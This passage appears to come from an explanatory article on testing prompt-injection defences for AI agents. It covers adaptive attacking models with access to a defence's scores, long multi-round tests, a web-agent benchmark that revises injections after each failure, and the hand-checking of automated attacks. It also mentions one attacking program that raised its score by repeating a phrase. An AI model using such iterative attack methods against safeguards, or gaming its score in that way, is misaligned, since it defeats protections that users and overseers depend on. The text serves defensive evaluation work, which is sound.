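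The tester should know how the defence works and have access to its scores, even if real attackers won't. A second test in which the tester sees only the verdicts would show how much protection secrecy adds. The attacking model should be at least as capable as the best one a real attacker could use, given how much Gemini 4 Argon's results changed with a stronger opponent.

The test also needs to be long enough. In Deep and colleagues' experiments, the attacker often made almost no progress for many rounds and then suddenly succeeded. A test of 25 rounds would have ended before any of the defences failed completely. It's better to report the resistance rate after 10, 50, 150 and 300 attempts than a single figure.

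Each attempt should start from the same state, so that one attack's effects don't influence the next. Chen and colleagues do this in BrowseSafe-Adapt, a test for web agents. The test starts with an injection found on a real page and revises it after each failure, using another model's explanation of what went wrong. It also searches across several strategies, because repeatedly editing the latest attempt tends to produce similar attacks.

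People should check an attacking program's successes by hand. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed little about the defence. They should also try to break the system themselves, since they may find attacks that the program misses.

The developer should repeat the false-alarm tests after every change to the detector, because a new version may resist more attacks simply by blocking more inputs, including harmless ones.
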